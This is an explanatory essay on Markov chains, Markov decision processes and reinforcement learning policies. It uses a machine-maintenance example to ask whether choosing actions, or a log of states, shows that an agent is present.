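# What makes a system an agent in Markov decision and reinforcement learning models

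## Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from one condition to another partly by chance and partly according to actions that someone or something takes. It extends an older model, the Markov chain, which describes random movement without actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, adopted the MDP in the late 1980s, and its textbooks call whatever supplies the actions "the agent". The word suggests some control over events, a border between the actor and its surroundings, aims, and perhaps an ability to learn. The difference between the two models determines how much of this the mathematics contains.

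### A machine that nobody touches

A workshop machine, for example, either works (W) or is broken (B) at each time step. Nobody looks after it. If it works now, it breaks by the next step with probability 0.2 and keeps working with probability 0.8. If it is broken, it recovers with probability 0.1, for instance because a jam clears, and stays broken with probability 0.9.

W and B are the states of this system. A state is a description of the system at one moment. The four probabilities fit into a transition matrix, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state:

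| | next W | next B |
|---|---|---|
| **now W** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **now B** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row sums to 1, because the machine has to end up somewhere. A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which a fixed matrix of this kind gives the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened before the present one. The last clause is the Markov property. In symbols, with S(t) for the state at time t:

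P(S(t+1) = s' | S(t) = s, and all earlier states) = P(S(t+1) = s' | S(t) = s)

A machine that broke a month ago has the same 0.1 chance of recovering by the next step as one that just broke.

Real machines often lack the Markov property, because their parts wear. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) recommend treating the property as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the machine breaks more readily the longer it has gone without an overhaul, "W or B" is not a Markov state, but "W or B, plus the number of steps since the overhaul" may be. A modeller can usually get the Markov property by adding such information to the state, but the model then has many more states.

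The matrix also determines the share of time, x, that the machine spends working in the long run. Over a long stretch, breakdowns and recoveries happen equally often, because the machine must recover before it can break again. Breakdowns happen at rate 0.2x and recoveries at rate 0.1(1 − x), so 0.2x = 0.1(1 − x), which gives x = 1/3. The average spell lengths give the same answer. A working spell lasts 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average and a broken spell 1/0.1 = 10, so the machine works for an average of 5 steps in every 15.

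The effect of the starting state fades over time. A machine that works at time 0 works at time t with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(0.7)^t, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.66, 0.562 and so on. After twenty steps, the probability is within a thousandth of 1/3, whether the machine started out working or broken.

The calculation would be the same if it were about an animal instead of a machine. *Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, credits the engineer Ronald Howard with picturing a chain as a frog jumping between lily pads. In *Frog in a lily pond*, Leskelä (2012) computed a two-pad version in which the frog leaves the east pad with probability 0.2 and the west pad with probability 0.1, the same probabilities as in the machine example. Most people would say a frog has more agency than a lathe, but the Markov chain cannot represent that difference.

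### Adding rewards

Suppose we assign the number 1 to each step that begins in W and 0 to each step that begins in B. These numbers are called rewards, and a Markov chain with rewards is a Markov reward process. The rewards score the machine's steps but don't change how it moves.

To compare streams of rewards, the modeller has to turn each one into a single number. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, describes three common ways to do this. The total reward is the sum of all rewards, which doesn't work for a process that never stops, because a stream of 1s and a stream of 100s both add up to infinity. The average reward per step avoids that problem but ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. The discounted reward multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the sum stays finite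 and earlier rewards count for more.

For the neglected machine the average is 1/3 per step from either starting state. With γ = 0.9 the starting state does make a difference. Write V(W) and V(B) for the expected discounted reward from each state. Each value equals the present reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state:

V(W) = 1 + 0.9 [0.8 V(W) + 0.2 V(B)]

V(B) = 0 + 0.9 [0.1 V(W) + 0.9 V(B)]

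The solution is V(W) ≈ 5.14 and V(B) ≈ 2.43. A working machine is worth about 2.7 more than a broken one, even if nobody intends to repair the machine.

Reward is the part of the model most likely to suggest a goal, and reinforcement learning uses it to represent one. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Even if that is right, it only explains how to express a goal that already exists. The neglected machine has a reward and an expected sum of rewards, but nothing in the model is trying to increase either.

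### Adding actions

Suppose next that at every step it is possible either to leave the machine alone or to service it. Servicing costs 0.3. A working machine that gets a service breaks with probability only 0.05, and a broken one recovers with probability 0.8. The model now looks like this:

| Present state | Action | Next W | Next B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | leave alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
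| W | service | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| B | leave alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | service | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Poole and Mackworth describe a Markov decision process (MDP) as a Markov chain with actions and rewards added. Their definition has four parts: a set of states S; a set of actions A; the transition dynamics P(s'|s,a), which give the probability of next state s' when action a occurs in state s; and a reward function R. The available actions may vary with the state. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot that collects empty drinks cans can search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but only search or wait when the battery is high.

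None of the four items that define a Markov decision process is an agent. Explanations of the definition mention an agent, but they relate it to the state in different ways. Poole and Mackworth describe P(s'|s,a) as the probability of the agent moving into state s', which suggests that the agent is what changes state. For Sutton and Barto, the state belongs to the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, and the agent receives a representation of the state. The equations are the same on either reading.

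A reader also can't tell from the numbers who or what is choosing. Poole and Mackworth illustrate their definition with Sam, who is healthy or sick each weekend and can relax or party. Sam stays healthy with probability 0.95 after relaxing and 0.7 after partying; when sick, Sam recovers with probability 0.5 after relaxing and 0.1 after partying. These probabilities form a two-state, two-action table like the machine's, with different entries.

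The Markov property extends from Markov chains to Markov decision processes by including the action, so the next state and the reward may depend on the past only through the present state and action. Puterman and Chan (2022) caution in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that the resulting states need not form a Markov chain if the choice of action depends on earlier history.

When every state offers exactly one action, P(s'|s,a) reduces to P(s'|s), and the MDP is a Markov chain with rewards. Puterman and Chan allow for individual states with only one action, which they call non-actionable. Their typical example is a state that the system can never leave, where the only action is "do nothing". If both service rows are removed from the table above, every state is non-actionable, and the machine again works a third of the time. The two "leave alone" rows are identical to the rows of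 the original matrix, and they describe an action only because the table now includes service as an alternative.

All of this assumes that whatever picks the action has access to the present state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it has only observations that depend on the state and may be ambiguous or noisy, such as the quality of the machine's last product. It must then choose using the history of observations, rewards and past actions, or a summary of that history, such as a probability that the machine is in state W.

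### How the chooser came to be "the agent"

The people who first worked with this model did not talk about agents. The mathematician Richard Bellman became interested in multistage decisions in the summer of 1949, while consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, according to his later colleague Dreyfus. Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) describes a physical system with state variables and times at which "we are called upon" to make a decision. Here "we" presumably means the mathematician and whoever has hired him.

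Three years later, Bellman (1957) gave the model its name in *A Markovian Decision Process*, which also uses a machine as an example. The paper takes up an equipment replacement problem that Dreyfus had studied. A machine produces items, some of them defective, and occasionally breaks down. It has k hidden sources of trouble. At each stage, the operator must choose whether to inspect one of them, repair or replace parts, or carry on until something goes wrong. Bellman's state listed how many items the machine had produced since the last inspection of each source, thus enlarging the state until the past no longer mattered. The aim was to find an inspection and replacement policy, a rule for what to do in each state, with the lowest expected cost per item.

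His method works backwards from the end. Let V(n, s) be the best expected total with n steps to go, starting from state s, and let V(0, s) = 0. Then

V(n, s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(n−1, s') ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. On the small machine above, with one step to go, a service never pays, because it costs 0.3 and there is no later step to benefit. So V(1, W) = 1 and V(1, B) = 0. With two steps to go and the machine broken, leaving it alone is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a service is worth −0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.5. The service now wins, even though it loses money on the spot. Bellman's main theorem concerns what happens as n grows. If every state can follow every other under every decision, with probabilities that stay above some fixed positive number, the best total grows in proportion to n, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state.

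Howard (2002) recalls in a memoir that he came to the same kind of model through a study for the retailer Sears, Roebuck on which customers should get catalogues. The model had about fifty states and changed state once a season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. As with the broken machine, the best mailing policy differed from the one with the highest immediate return. The predicted gain was a few per cent of profitability, or several million dollars a year. He published the resulting method, policy iteration, in 1960. It improves whole policies directly. He had not known of Bellman's ideas on the subject, though he thought his adviser might have.

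The word "agent" fits the Sears study oddly because the model represented customers, who read catalogues and decided what to buy, as states and transition probabilities, and treated mailings as the "actions".

The vocabulary changed with reinforcement learning. Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research in England, had read a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on a program that learned to balance a pole, and he wanted a theory to explain why it worked. As Watkins tells it in *Turing Award 2025*, he found one in a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus. The book's methods computed the best policy from a fully known MDP. Watkins asked whether "a small animal or agent" living inside an MDP could learn the best policy if it did not know the MDP's structure and met only one state at a time. His thesis of May 1989 introduced Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action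 in each state from experience.

Later work kept that picture. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines the subject as the problem faced by an agent that must learn through trial and error. The new word accompanied a real change in the problem, since Watkins's animal has to learn, whereas Bellman's "we" already had the probabilities. But Sutton and Barto give a simpler reason for using it. They explain in a footnote that they write "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because the former mean something to a wider audience. Puterman and Chan prefer "decision maker", and note that computer scientists and engineers often use "agent" or "controller" to allow for an inanimate decision maker. Swapping one term for another doesn't change an equation in any of these books.

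Calling something an agent doesn't show that it is one, so we have to look at what actions add to the model. In the machine example, they add two rows to the table of probabilities. The Markov chain had one row for each state, which made it a complete forecast: a working machine is still working at the next step with probability 0.8. The MDP doesn't give such a forecast, because that probability is 0.8 or 0.95 depending on the action, and the table doesn't specify which action is taken. A mechanic could select the action, but so could a timer that triggers a service every tenth step. This raises the question of whether selecting the action is enough to make something an agent.

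## How a policy puts control into the model

The mechanic and the timer both supply the actions, which the machine's table of probabilities leaves open. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or after each history (the record of states and actions up to the present). A policy is usually written π, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. In *MDP Model of Agency*, lecture material from the University of Washington, the agent only consults a policy at each step and takes the resulting action.

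### Kinds of policy

A deterministic policy gives a single action probability 1 in each state, such as servicing the machine when it is broken and otherwise leaving it alone. A stochastic policy may spread the probability over several actions, as when a coin toss at every step decides whether to service the machine.

Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. A history-dependent policy can use the whole record, a Markov policy uses only the present state and the time, and a stationary policy applies one unchanging rule to the present state. The timer's policy is Markov but not stationary because its action depends on the step number. A mechanic who services the machine only if it was also broken one step earlier has a history-dependent policy. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, explain why a rule that never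 changes has to ignore the past. At time 0 the history contains only the starting state, so the rule can use only a state, and the same rule must apply at every later step.

Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, fits a program that learns into this scheme by describing it with two rules. The first maps states to actions and changes as the program learns. The second maps whole histories to action probabilities and stays the same throughout. Suppose a Q-learning program runs the machine. Its estimates after a hundred steps depend on what happened in those steps, but its code already determines how likely it is to order a service after each possible history. Van Roy argues that the agent, seen from the environment, is just this second rule. Two programs with different code but the same second rule would produce the same distribution of histories.

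### Which factors the chooser sets

Suppose the machine starts out working, the mechanic leaves it alone, it breaks, the mechanic services it, and it works again. The probability of this trajectory is a product with one factor for each thing that happened:

P(trajectory) = μ(W) × π(leave|W) × P(B|W, leave) × π(service|B) × P(W|B, service)

Here μ(W) is the probability that the machine starts in W. In general, for a trajectory with T steps,

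P(s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … × π(a_{T−1}|s_{T−1}) P(s_T|s_{T−1},a_{T−1})

After the starting factor, policy terms and transition terms alternate. If the policy depends on history, each policy term uses the whole record up to time t instead of the state. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* state that a starting distribution, a policy and the transition probabilities together determine exactly one distribution over infinite trajectories, which makes this description complete.

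In the example, the transition terms are 0.2 and 0.8 under every policy, and their product is 0.16. If the machine always starts in W, a mechanic who services it only when it is broken produces this trajectory with probability 0.16. A mechanic who decides by coin toss at each step produces it with probability 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. A mechanic who never services the machine produces this trajectory with probability 0.

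The chooser sets only the policy terms. No policy can change where the machine starts or make a service succeed with probability above 0.8. The chooser influences the transition terms indirectly, because the action determines which of them enters the product. *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, an early paper on controlling such systems, says that the decisions determine which probability laws operate on the system. When the machine is broken, the mechanic can choose between a law with a 0.1 chance of recovery and one with a 0.8 chance.

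Reinforcement learning exploits this separation. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, consider a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and ask how its expected reward changes when θ changes. Taking the logarithm of the product above turns it into a sum. Differentiating the sum with respect to θ removes every term that does not contain θ, and that includes the starting term and all the transition terms. The remaining expression is

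∇V = E[ R(τ) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

where R(τ) is the total discounted reward of trajectory τ and the sum runs over its steps. A program can estimate this average from trajectories it has recorded, and then adjust θ so that actions from high-reward trajectories become more likely. It could learn to order services for a broken machine without ever having a figure for how often services succeed.

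The alternation of terms depends on actions taking effect at once. Derman, Dalal and Mannor study the case where each action takes effect m steps after it is selected. The first m actions to take effect come from an existing queue, and each later one depends on the history up to m steps earlier. In general, the states no longer form a Markov chain, even under a stationary policy. For instance, if the mechanic always arrives one step after the call, the machine's next state depends on both its present state and whether somebody called at the previous step.

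### The induced chain

Without delays, a stationary policy and the transition dynamics combine into a single table. The process can get from s to s' by way of any available action. It takes action a and then reaches s' with probability π(a|s)P(s'|s,a), and since only one action happens at a time, the probabilities for the different actions add up:

P_π(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

The new table defines the Markov chain that the policy induces. We average rewards over actions in the same way: R_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) R(s,a). Ahilan (2023) points out in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* that the states and rewards then form a Markov reward process, the same kind of object as the neglected machine. The action no longer appears in the notation because we have summed over it.

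Under the coin-flip policy, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875, and a broken one recovers with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. If x is the share of time the machine works, breakdowns and recoveries balance in the long run when 0.125x = 0.45(1 − x), which gives x = 0.783. The expected reward per step is 0.85 in W and −0.15 in B, so the long-run average is 0.633.

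With two states and two actions there are 2 × 2 = 4 deterministic stationary policies. The same calculation for each of them gives:

| Policy | Working machine keeps working | Broken machine recovers | Long-run share of time working | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never service | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always service | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.641 |
| Service only when broken | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
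| Service only when working | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| Flip a coin each step | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.783 | 0.633 |

The top row shows the neglected machine again. Constant servicing keeps the machine working the most, but it subtracts 0.3 from the reward at every step, so its average reward is lower than that of "service only when broken". Under that policy, the machine is working at the next step with probability 0.8 whatever its present state. The policy with the best average reward therefore produces a sequence of Ws and Bs that looks like independent tosses of a biased coin.

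Randomizing once at the start can give a different average reward from randomizing at every step. If one of the four deterministic policies is chosen at random and kept throughout, the expected average reward is the mean of the four, about 0.545. This is well below the 0.633 from fresh tosses, because half the time the chosen policy never repairs a breakdown. Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that, for any initial draw of this kind, some policy that chooses actions step by step gives the process exactly the same probabilities. For the machine, that policy tosses a coin on the first visit to each state and repeats the decision on every later visit. It is history-dependent because it requires a memory of earlier decisions.

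A history-dependent policy does not generally induce a Markov chain on W and B. One solution, given in Van Roy's notes, is to treat the history itself as the state. The next history is the current one plus one more action and outcome, so its probability depends only on the current history. Any policy, including a learning program's, then induces a Markov chain, though the chain's states grow longer at every step.

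### Choosing the best policy

To compare policies we need a score. The value V_π(s) is the expected discounted reward when the process starts in s and follows π. For a stationary policy it satisfies

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_π(s') ]

This is the equation for the neglected machine, with an average over actions added. With γ = 0.9 the solutions are:

| Policy | Value from W | Value from B |
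|---|---|---|
| Never service | 5.14 | 2.43 |
| Always service | 6.48 | 5.32 |
| Service only when broken | 7.66 | 6.36 |
| Service only when working | 5.66 | 2.68 |
| Flip a coin each step | 6.68 | 5.06 |

Ahilan ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its value is at least as high in every state, so some pairs of policies can't be ranked. For example, flipping a coin is better than always servicing the machine if the machine starts out working, but worse if it starts out broken. This might suggest that in some decision processes no policy is best in every state.

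In fact a finite MDP with discounting always has a policy that does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from all starting states at once, even when the competition includes policies that randomise or remember everything. Their argument starts from the Markov property. Once the process has reached s', the past makes no further difference to what can happen, so the best achievable future from s' is the same for every history that leads there. A memory cannot improve on it. Nor can randomising, because an average of several expected rewards is never larger than the largest of them. It remains to pick the best action in each state, on the assumption that the best choices follow:

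V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation, the infinite-horizon version of Bellman's backward calculation. It has exactly one solution. *The Fundamental Theorem* shows this by putting two different guesses for V* into the right-hand side. The largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses, so repeating the step makes all guesses converge to the same solution.

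For the machine, the policy "service only when broken" gives the optimal values, V*(W) = 7.66 and V*(B) = 6.36. We can check this by trying the other action in each state. Servicing a working machine is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 7.66 + 0.05 × 6.36) ≈ 7.54, which is less than 7.66. Leaving a broken machine alone is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 7.66 + 0.9 × 6.36) ≈ 5.84, which is less than 6.36.

The only new symbol in the optimality equation is "max", but it changes what information the calculation needs. The value of "never service" depends only on the two "leave alone" rows of the machine's table, so it would be the same if servicing were useless. Finding the best policy requires all four rows, including those for actions that the best policy never takes, because we have to compare the alternatives, which we don't do when we forecast from the induced chain.

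Howard's policy iteration makes the comparison repeatedly. If it starts from "never service", the values are 5.14 for a working machine and 2.43 for a broken one. Servicing the machine once and then never again raises these to 5.20 and 3.84, so the method moves to "always service". Under that policy, leaving a working machine alone for one step is worth 6.62, against 6.48 for servicing it, so the method drops preventive service but keeps repair. Another round changes nothing. Preventive service is worthwhile here only if breakdowns go unrepaired. The method has to evaluate whole policies because the value of an action in one state depends on what the policy prescribes in the others. Listing every policy would be impractical for larger problems, because fifty states with two actions each have about 10^15 deterministic stationary policies.

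The best policy also depends on the discount factor. A repair lowers the reward by 0.3 now and raises it only later. If γ is below about 0.33, the later reward counts for too little, and the best policy is never to service the machine. This policy induces the same chain as that of the machine nobody looks after, so no one could tell the two apart from a record of the states alone.

### What a memory can add

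Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved a result that covers all policies, not just the optimal ones. For a given starting state, every history-dependent policy has a matching policy that uses only the present state and the time. At every time step, the two policies give each combination of state and action the same probability. Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020), in *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to build the matching policy. In state x at time t, it picks each action with the probability that the original policy picks that action at time t, given that the process is then in x.

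Suppose the machine starts out working, and the mechanic services it when it is broken only if it was also broken one step earlier. If the machine is broken at step 1, it has only just broken, so the mechanic leaves it alone. At step 2 the machine is broken with probability 0.34. This is the sum of 0.16, the probability that it has just broken, and 0.18, the probability that it was already broken at step 1. The matching policy therefore services a broken machine with probability 0 at step 1 and 0.18/0.34 ≈ 0.53 at step 2. Under both policies, the machine is broken at step 3 with probability 0.312. The general proof also proceeds one step at a time. If the two policies have the same state-action probabilities at one step, they have the same state probabilities at the next, because the transition dynamics are the same. The construction then makes the action probabilities agree at that step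 too.

The match holds only for the given starting state. If the machine starts out broken and is still broken at step 1, it has been broken for two steps, and the matching policy has to service it with probability 1 instead of 0.

The matching policy also reproduces the frequencies but not the trajectories. The original mechanic never services a machine that has just broken, whereas the matching policy does so about half the time at step 2. This is harmless for most purposes because, as Feinberg and colleagues note, the expected discounted reward and the average reward depend only on the state-action probabilities. But the variance of the total reward depends on how the rewards along a single trajectory vary together. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) therefore considers policies that can depend on the reward accumulated so far as well as the present state.

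Side conditions can also make a randomised policy better than any deterministic stationary one, and Derman and Strauch had such problems in mind. Suppose the workshop can service the machine on at most 10 per cent of steps in the long run. The only deterministic stationary policy within that limit is never to service, which earns 0.333 per step. Servicing a broken machine at random, with probability 0.23, also stays within the limit and earns about 0.537 per step.

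### Three meanings of control

People who work with these models use "control" to mean at least three things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

One condition for control is having more than one action, but it is very weak. Derman and Strauch call the system "controlled" (their quotation marks) when somebody makes one of a finite number of possible decisions. *The Fundamental Theorem* mentions in passing that we can duplicate any action by giving the copy the same transition probabilities and rewards. An unconnected button on the machine would be a copy of "leave alone". If these were the only two actions, the mechanic would face a decision at every step, but every policy would have the same induced chain and the same value.

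A stronger meaning is that the actions make a difference. At least two actions available in the same state then have to lead to different probabilities, and the definition has to specify whether these are probabilities of next states or of rewards. Esther Derman and colleagues give an example with two states in which the process switches state with probability p regardless of the action. The reward is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise, so the chooser has no effect on the state but fully controls the reward and can collect 1 at every step. If the action takes effect only after a delay, the chooser has to predict the state at that time. With p = 0.9, the best deterministic stationary policy then earns the equivalent of 0.9 per step after a delay of one step, and 0.66 after a delay of five. This task is closer to forecasting than to maintaining a machine. In the workshop example,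 servicing the machine affects both the state and the reward, and how much difference the actions make has to be measured.

The coin-flip policy makes a difference in this sense, because it keeps the machine working 78 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. But how the coin lands has no connection to the fact that a service repairs the machine, so it would be odd to say that the coin looks after the machine.

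The coin lacks the third kind of control, in which actions are selected for their results. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) defines an agent as a function from the past path to an action, and judges agents by "the quality of the control which they exert", measured by expected reward. But a respectable average reward doesn't prove that anyone took the results into account, since the coin scores 0.633 and constant servicing scores 0.641. Van Roy places the connection with results in the design work, where the environment is given and the designer builds the agent to achieve particular goals. Policy iteration does this kind of work on the machine when it drops the preventive service because the predicted reward is higher without it.

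A mechanic could also service only broken machines out of habit, without ever comparing that policy with another. The habit and the computed solution have the same π(a|s) in every state, so they induce the same chain and give the same 0.74 per step. The MDP doesn't represent how a policy came about, including whether the results played any part in selecting the actions.

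## Why a sequence of states cannot show that an agent produced it

Two workshops each keep a log of whether their machine is working or broken at every step. In one workshop, a mechanic services the machine only when it is broken, and the repair succeeds with probability 0.8 per step. In the other, nobody services the machine, but a reset mechanism clears a fault with probability 0.8 per step. Both machines break with probability 0.2 per step when they are working. Longer logs wouldn't show which workshop has the mechanic, because they would only give better estimates of these two probabilities, which are the same in both workshops.

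Even the accounts may not be enough to tell whether an agent produced the sequence. Each service costs 0.3, which lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.74 per step, but the accounts would be the same if each reset attempt used up parts worth 0.3.

Andrei Markov developed his chains in a dispute over a similar inference. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (American Scientist, 2013) recounts that the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov argued in 1902 that voluntary acts are like independent events, with no causal links between them. He believed that averages settle down only when events are independent. Crime statistics settle down, so he concluded that the acts behind them must be voluntary. This attempt to support a religious doctrine with statistics prompted Markov's work, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Markov, Andrei Andreevich*. In 1906 Markov proved that averages also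 settle down in a two-state chain, where each state depends on the one before, as long as all four transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The neglected machine is such a chain, and the share of time it spends working settles at a third.

Successive states are independent in both workshops above, with the mechanic and without, so Nekrasov's other assumption, that independence is a mark of free choice, also fails.

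Markov later applied his method to the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He counted 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, where independent letters would have given about 3,731. His counts imply that a vowel follows another vowel with probability 0.13 and follows a consonant with probability 0.66. A random generator using only those two probabilities would match the pair counts on average, although its output would be gibberish. Pushkin chose his words, but the pair counts alone are no evidence that he did.

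### Many ways to split a chain

The two workshops correspond to two ways of splitting the same chain into a policy and transition dynamics. There are many others. Here are four accounts of why a broken machine recovers with probability 0.8:

| Account | Chance of recovery under each action | Probability of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can act on the machine | 0.8 | 1 |
| A mechanic always services it | 0.8 if serviced, 0.1 if left alone | 1 and 0 |
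| A mechanic tosses a coin between two kinds of repair | 1 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| An operator has a switch that sets the next state | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

The operator's switch works for any chain. If there is one action for each state, and action s' always moves the system to s', then a policy that takes action s' in state s with probability P(s'|s) reproduces the chain exactly. The dynamics are then deterministic, and all the randomness is in the policy. A model with only one action can also reproduce the chain, with all the randomness in the dynamics. A continuum of other models splits the randomness between the two. For example, any two actions with recovery chances q above 0.8 and r below it give an overall chance of 0.8 if the policy takes the better one with probability (0.8 − r)/(q − r).

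*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The television may be faulty, or someone out of shot may have a remote control, and the video is the same in either case. Schur's proof that outcomes do not uniquely determine the probabilities of actions and their effects uses only two outcomes, each with probability 1/2. They could come from two equally likely actions that each guarantee a different outcome, or from two equally likely actions that each make a different outcome three times as likely as the other.

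Someone who already knows the machine's transition table can work out how often the mechanic services it. If a broken machine recovers with probability 0.8 when serviced and 0.1 when left alone, an observed recovery rate of 0.45 means that the mechanic services it half the time. This works only if the actions have different effects. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares the difficulty to recovering a number from its square, since 1 and −1 have the same square. Different actions can likewise lead to the same change of state, especially when uncontrolled events also contribute.

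The two workshops do differ in what would happen under another policy. If the mechanic went on holiday, the serviced machine would recover with probability 0.1 per step, while the self-resetting one would still recover with probability 0.8. The induced chain does not show this difference because it contains only the transition probabilities under the policy that was in force.

### What other evidence can add

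Suppose the workshop's log also lists the services. Under the policy "service only when broken", every W is paired with "leave alone" and every B with "service", so the log covers only two of the four rows in the machine's table. It has no record of a broken machine being left alone, so the machine could still be resetting itself, with the service having no effect.

If a mechanic tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to service the machine, the log would eventually cover all four rows and would show recovery rates of 0.8 with a service and 0.1 without. This comparison is fair because the coin toss does not depend on the machine's condition. If the mechanic instead skipped the faults that looked hopeless, services would seem more effective than they are.

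Recorded actions are often scarce. Video of people doing things is plentiful, but it rarely comes with the commands a robot would need to do the same. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) analyses a method by Schmidt and Jiang that infers stand-in actions from video, then matches them to real actions using a much smaller set of labelled examples.

Observing several policies can partly make up for missing action data. Schur considers several demonstrators who act on the same system under different policies. If a television changes channel equally often for every viewer, the television itself is probably causing the changes. If the rate varies between viewers, their actions must be responsible, provided that who is watching affects the television in no other way. The same condition matters in a workshop, where a night mechanic may see a machine recover more often simply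 because it runs cooler at night.

Schur proves that this variation can reveal both the transition dynamics and the policies, up to the names of the actions, if the demonstrators differ enough. Of all the combinations of dynamics and policies that fit the data, the method selects the one whose actions have the least spread-out effects. Suppose three mechanics get recovery rates of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.8, and we know that there are two actions. The method gives the actions recovery chances of 0.1 and 0.8, which is correct because the first mechanic never services a broken machine and the third always does. Without the first mechanic's data, the method would wrongly give 0.45 instead of 0.1. With only two actions, "differ enough" means that each action has some demonstrator who always takes it in the state in question. The method would still not show which action is the service, but a few recorded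 actions would.

An experimenter can get the missing comparison by intervening rather than only observing: locking the mechanic out for a while and checking whether recoveries become rarer. If they do, the services made a difference. But the result would be the same if a sensor had been triggering the services and the experimenter had unplugged it.

### Learning programs form chains too

A program that learns might seem to produce a more distinctive sequence of states, because it treats a broken machine differently after a thousand steps than it did at the start, whereas a Markov chain has fixed transition probabilities.

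A much simpler kind of memory already has this effect. Take the mechanic who services a broken machine only if it was also broken one step earlier. In the log, a machine that has just broken recovers with probability 0.1, and one that has been broken for longer recovers with probability 0.8. The sequence of Ws and Bs therefore isn't a Markov chain. If we add what the mechanic remembers, we get three states:

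| | next W | next just broken | next broken for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **now W** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **now just broken** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **now broken for longer** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

In this Markov chain, the machine works about 70 per cent of the time. The same chain would also describe an unattended machine whose reset mechanism needs a step to warm up. Because the log lacks the Markov property, something must store information about the past, but that could be a mechanic or a heating element.

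*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) gives the general construction for a chooser with finite memory m. An action occurs with a probability that depends on the memory, the environment then moves to a new state, and finally the memory changes in response to the action and the new observation o'. Multiplying the three probabilities and summing over actions gives the joint chain:

P(s', m' | s, m) = Σ_a π(a|m) P(s'|s,a) U(m'|m,a,o')

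Here U is the rule that updates the memory. The expression depends only on the current pair (s, m), so the environment and memory together form a Markov chain.

For a Q-learning program, the memory is its table of estimated values, and learning is the update rule U. The table can take many more values than a mechanic's memory of one step, but the formula has the same structure. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) studies a version in which each update moves an estimate the same fraction of the way toward its new target. It treats the data and the estimates as one chain with unchanging transition probabilities and proves that the chain converges to a unique long-run distribution. If that fraction shrinks over time, as it does in many learning programs, the memory also has to include a step counter.

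### The argument from a fixed policy

These results suggest a short argument against calling such systems agents:

1. A system that runs a fixed policy moves through its states as a Markov chain.
2. A Markov chain contains no agent.
3. Therefore, a system that runs a fixed policy contains no agent.

A fixed policy yields a Markov chain if we enlarge the state, if necessary to include the entire history. The chain may then have infinitely many states, though *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) notes that a policy with finite memory yields a chain with finitely many states.

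But the argument would then also apply to a learning program, since it too has a fixed rule that maps histories to action probabilities. It would apply to the human mechanic as well if the laws of physics give fixed probabilities for what a brain does next. Someone who accepts this can keep the argument but can't use it to distinguish mechanics from machines.

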